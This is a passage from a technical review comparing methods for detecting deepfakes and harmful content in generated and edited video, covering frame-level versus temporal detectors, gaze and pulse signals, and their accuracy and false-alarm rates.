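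The streaming study by Cao and colleagues provides indirect evidence. Its frame moderator removed about 93% of the exposure in pornography streams that opened on the harmful scene. Its detectors could therefore recognise nudity in generated frames, although similar detectors had helped to label the harm. General video distortion is thus unlikely to explain why the detectors did so much worse on streams where the harmful scene came later.

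Blur and low resolution could still matter for small or fast-moving objects, such as a knife in someone's hand. An operator can avoid damage from encoding by scoring frames as they leave the decoder, before compressing them for the viewer. It can also train its classifier further on labelled frames from its own generator, as Li and colleagues did. To measure how much worse the classifier does on video frames than on still images, the operator would need human-labelled examples of both that show similar scenes. Otherwise, as in the benchmark, a difference in content could be mistaken for an effect of video.

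### Short edits inside real video

Umur, Güşlü and Delibasoglu tested detectors on real videos with one generated segment inserted in *Detecting Temporally Localized Manipulations in Authentic Video Streams* (June 2026). In each of 100 videos, they used the 100th frame as the starting image for an AI-generated segment, then returned to the original footage. Most segments had between 125 and 262 frames, or about 5 to 11 seconds at 24 frames per second.

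Their first detector scored each frame separately, using a general image model and a small classifier trained mainly on still images. It performed barely better than guessing, since only 31.1% of the frames it flagged were fake, compared with about 29% of all frames. It found 22.3% of the fake frames. Taking a vote over 21 neighbouring frames reduced the share of flagged frames that were fake to 24.5% and the share of fake frames found to 21.7%, because the individual scores contained too little information for voting to help.

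The second detector used the same image model without any training on fakes. It measured how much the model's description of the picture changed from each frame to the next:

$$d_t = 1 - \frac{v_t \cdot v_{t+1}}{\lVert v_t\rVert\,\lVert v_{t+1}\rVert}$$

Here $v_t$ is the list of numbers that describes frame $t$. The distance $d_t$ is near zero when the model represents two frames similarly. The detector marked a jump when the distance was unusually large compared with the distances for about 30 surrounding frames, and it labelled every frame from the first jump to the last as fake. Of the frames it flagged, 83.0% were fake, and it found 53.6% of the fake frames.

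The result shows that comparing neighbouring frames can reveal where someone has joined two pieces of video. It doesn't show that a temporal detector is better at recognising fake content, because this one never evaluates the content and could react the same way to an ordinary cut between two real shots. A generated stream has no join between real and fake footage, and harm can develop gradually.

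The second detector also raised false alarms in 5 of 100 unedited videos, for example when the light changed or the camera jerked. With so few videos, the true rate could be from about 2% to 11%. The unedited videos contained 37,423 frames, about 26 minutes at 24 frames per second, so the detector raised a false alarm roughly every five minutes. One of the five videos accounted for 406 of the 865 wrongly flagged frames, another example of errors coming in long runs.

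A live version would also have to wait, because the published method compares each distance with both earlier and later ones and can't identify the last jump until the video has ended. A moderator might still score extra frames after a sudden jump, since a false alarm would then waste only some computing time.

### Waiting for a gaze or a pulse

Some temporal signs take much longer to appear. *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* (Kohler, Vijaykumar and Imtiaz, 2025) describes a method for detecting callers who impersonate someone with a live face swap. It estimates where on the screen the caller is looking and relates this to the other person's face and to who is speaking. People tend to look at their partner's face more when listening than when talking, and a face swap can distort these patterns.

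The detector needs 1,800 frames, or about a minute of video, before it can make its first classification. Its accuracy was 82.5% on recordings of 47 volunteers. It averaged 99% on one face-swapping tool but only 73% on the more convincing one. Each genuine recording had two fake versions, so if the test kept that ratio, labeling every video fake would have been 67% accurate.

Waiting 1 minute and 12 seconds for a vote among three overlapping windows raised accuracy by only about half a percentage point. A vote among 60 windows raised it by about seven points but took roughly six minutes longer. On a generated stream at 24 frames per second, a viewer would see 1,440 frames during a one-minute wait.

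Detecting a pulse takes several seconds of video. *PulseGuard* (Harraq and Aldwairi, 2026) studied talking faces animated from a single photograph, which has no pulse to carry over, whereas a face swap can retain some of the pulse in the original video. The system extracts a pulse-like signal from 160 frames, which last 5.3 seconds at 30 frames per second and 6.7 seconds at 24. On the generator that Cao and colleagues used, 160 frames would last 10 seconds, twice the length of their main test streams.

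The system's overall AUC was 0.826, but it ranged from 0.617 to 0.937 depending on which generator made the fake. When the researchers left one generator out of the training data, the system's AUC on that generator averaged 0.754. An older pulse detector, whose creators had reported an AUC of 0.999 on face swaps, reached only 0.576 on these talking faces.

Harraq and Aldwairi found that other ways of extracting a signal from the video worked about as well, so their system may be detecting some pattern in how colours change other than a pulse. Frame rate does not appear to explain the system's performance. The real videos ran at 30 frames per second and the fakes at 24 or 25, but when the researchers converted everything to 30, the AUC rose from 0.822 to 0.846.

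These waits are long because the evidence accumulates slowly. Other temporal signs take much less time to detect. Benhama and colleagues use 20 frames, which last 0.8 seconds at their 25 frames per second, about as long as one chunk in the streaming study. Most harmful actions should also take only seconds to recognise. After the first window, a moderator can shorten the delay by updating its verdict with each new frame, but harm that has just begun will fill only a small part of the window.

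### Shuffled frames and missing parts

As in the streaming study, a temporal detector may do better for reasons other than frame order. Ganiyusufoglu, Ngô and colleagues partly controlled for this by training five detectors on the same videos (*Spatio-temporal Features for Generalized Detection of Deepfake Videos*, 2020). Xception and EfficientNet scored single frames and averaged the results. A recurrent network processed EfficientNet's descriptions of 16 frames (about five seconds) in order. R3D and I3D applied filters to blocks of neighbouring frames.

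The researchers first trained the detectors on all five kinds of face manipulation in the dataset. They then left out one kind at a time and measured how often each detector caught it. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from their accuracy figures for the first test.

| Detector | Familiar fakes caught | Real videos wrongly flagged | Unfamiliar fakes caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xception (single frames) | 97.3% | 0% | 7.0% |
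| EfficientNet (single frames) | 97.0% | 0% | 7.6% |
| Recurrent network | 99.4% | 2.9% | 29.0% |
| R3D (blocks of frames) | 98.0% | 6.4% | 51.1% |
| I3D (blocks of frames) | 96.4% | 19.3% | 62.7% |

Averaged frame scores matched the temporal detectors on familiar fakes and raised fewer false alarms, but the temporal detectors caught far more unfamiliar fakes. Some of that advantage may come from flagging all videos more readily, since I3D wrongly flagged 27 of the 140 real ones. The study reports results at only one threshold, so we can't tell how many more fakes the frame-level detectors would have caught at a lower one.

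When Ganiyusufoglu and colleagues shuffled the frames, the recurrent network did about as well as before, while the detector that processed blocks of frames got worse. The recurrent network therefore wasn't relying on frame order when it caught four times as many unfamiliar fakes as EfficientNet. Combining information from several frames can evidently help even when their order doesn't matter.

*The Effectiveness of Temporal Dependency in Deepfake Video Detection* (Rowan and Pears, 2022) also compared detectors with and without a connection between frames. For detectors that learned their own features, the connection significantly improved the classification of real footage, which means fewer false alarms. This is the opposite of the pattern in the table, so temporal information doesn't consistently push errors in one direction.

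Some detectors depend on frame order. *Beyond Spatial Frequency* (2025) presents one that analyses how quickly each pixel changes over time. Shuffling its 32 input frames reduced its performance by 43.8%. A drop is expected because shuffling turns smooth changes into rapid ones. But playing a video backwards doesn't change the frequencies in a pixel's brightness or their strengths. A moderator that used only those strengths could detect flashing but couldn't tell someone climbing over a railing from someone climbing back.

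Recent generators have changed what temporal detectors need to look for. Older face swaps flickered, but in October 2026 Wang and colleagues reported that AI-generated videos now tend to be too regular, with neighbouring frames more alike than in real footage. Their detector summarises this regularity in six numbers and combines them with a general description of the video. Across five benchmarks, the six numbers alone gave an AUC of 0.946, the general description alone 0.972, and both together 0.979. Removing the six numbers therefore lowered the AUC by only 0.007. But the general description comes from a model that processes eight frames, so it may already include some temporal information.

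Wang and colleagues also compared existing detectors on generated video. FID, the image detector that shuffles patches, reached an AUC of 0.876 with its results averaged over frames. It beat 9 of the 14 video methods, though the best three all scored above 0.92. The other image detector, NPR, reached only 0.753, so the gap between the two image detectors was larger than the gap between FID and the best video method.
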